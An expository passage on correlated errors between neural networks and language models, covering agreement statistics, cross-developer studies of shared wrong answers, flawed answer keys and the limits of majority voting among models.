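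| | Error of each network | Disagreement | Ratio | Mistakes that the other network repeats | Chance-adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.38 |
| Fewer errors | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.44 |
| More shared errors | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 75% | 0.69 |
| Both changes | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 75% | 0.72 |

Disagreement falls from 20% to 10% in the second and third rows. In the second row, the networks are more accurate, and each still repeats half of the other's mistakes. In the third row, neither network has improved, and comparing them reveals fewer of their mistakes than before.

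Chance-adjusted agreement rises when two networks make fewer errors but still share the same fraction of them. Two networks that err on 20% of inputs would share a fifth of their mistakes by chance, while two that err on 10% would share a tenth. If both pairs actually share half their mistakes, the more accurate pair exceeds chance by more.

Among the ImageNet classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues tested, the larger networks made fewer errors and shared a larger proportion of them. The ResNet-50 networks had a 24% error rate and disagreed on about 16% of images. BiT, the larger pretrained network, had a 14% error rate and disagreed on about 6%. If the ratio of disagreement to error rate had stayed at ResNet-50's already low 0.66, BiT's disagreement would have been about 9%. Fewer errors thus account for about 7 of the 10 percentage points by which disagreement fell, and the greater sharing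 of errors accounts for the other 3. The extra sharing may not come from BiT's size, because all the BiT runs started from the same pretrained weights.

### Language models from different developers

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model several times, but many developers have trained their own and published the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used such answers to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One set came from the website HuggingFace and another from Stanford's HELM project, and both used multiple-choice exam questions:

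| Source | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

When two models were both wrong, their answers matched more often than random wrong answers would for all pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of those on HELM. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

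In a regression of these rates on the models' characteristics, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often. On HELM, the fitted rate for two models from different companies is about 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

The match rate doesn't measure how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models each miss 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both miss. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions, they disagree on 45.6%, and the ratio of disagreement to error is 1.52. If both are wrong on 20% and the match rate is still 60%, they disagree on 28%, and the ratio is 0.93.

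Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to every HELM question went to one option, two models choosing independently would match about 60% of the time when both were wrong. These would still be real shared mistakes, but the question would be partly the cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using all the other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. It also measures how often two models fail together, as the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. For the two-class pairs in the table of fewer and shared errors, this measure is 0.33 in the first two rows and 0.60 in the last two, so it separates the two changes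 just as the ratio does.

### Flawed answer keys

Errors in an answer key could make accurate models appear to share mistakes. If the key lists a wrong option as correct, every model that chooses the right one is marked wrong.

Suppose 2% of the questions on a four-option test have such a flaw, and models otherwise make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models with a true accuracy of 60% would give the same answer to about 35% of the questions that both appear to miss, close to the one third expected by chance. At a true accuracy of 92%, the figure would be about 76%, because most of the questions that both appear to miss would be flawed. More accurate models would therefore seem to make more similar mistakes, even though their real mistakes were independent.

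It is unknown how far errors in answer keys explain the published results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with about 12,000 questions. All 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions. On one question, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The key is clearly worth checking for these seven questions, but a common misconception could produce the same pattern. Seven questions are also too few to explain much of the overall agreement.

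The third test by Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and treated human ratings as the truth. After they subtracted the human ratings, the models' deviations typically correlated at about 0.65. But because they subtracted the same human rating from every model's score, any error in that rating appears in every model's deviation. If this shared error had nearly twice the variance of the models' own independent errors, it would produce the whole correlation. Kim and colleagues note that such ratings are subjective.

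### Similarity as capability grows

Goel and colleagues tested the link between agreement and accuracy while removing some of these influences. They took the answers of 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that versions of one developer's model would not inflate the similarity. Chance-adjusted agreement rose strongly with accuracy on both tests.

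Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using Mamba instead of the usual transformer architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

These checks do not rule out flawed keys, and the rise does not prove that models share a larger fraction of their mistakes. In the two-class example, chance-adjusted agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.44 when errors halved, even though the shared fraction stayed the same. Reporting the disagreement-to-error ratio at each accuracy level would show how much of the trend comes from a larger shared fraction.

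Models from different developers differ in size, training data and often architecture, as well as in seed. If they still give the same wrong answers, the likely causes are things they have in common. Developers may train on much of the same web text, use similar methods, or include the outputs of other developers' models in their data. Misleading questions also affect all models. None of these studies separates the causes, and agreement between developers' models does not show how closely two runs of one model would agree.

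Shared errors limit the accuracy of majority voting among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but the vote also counted weak and strong models equally.

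At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. But if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.
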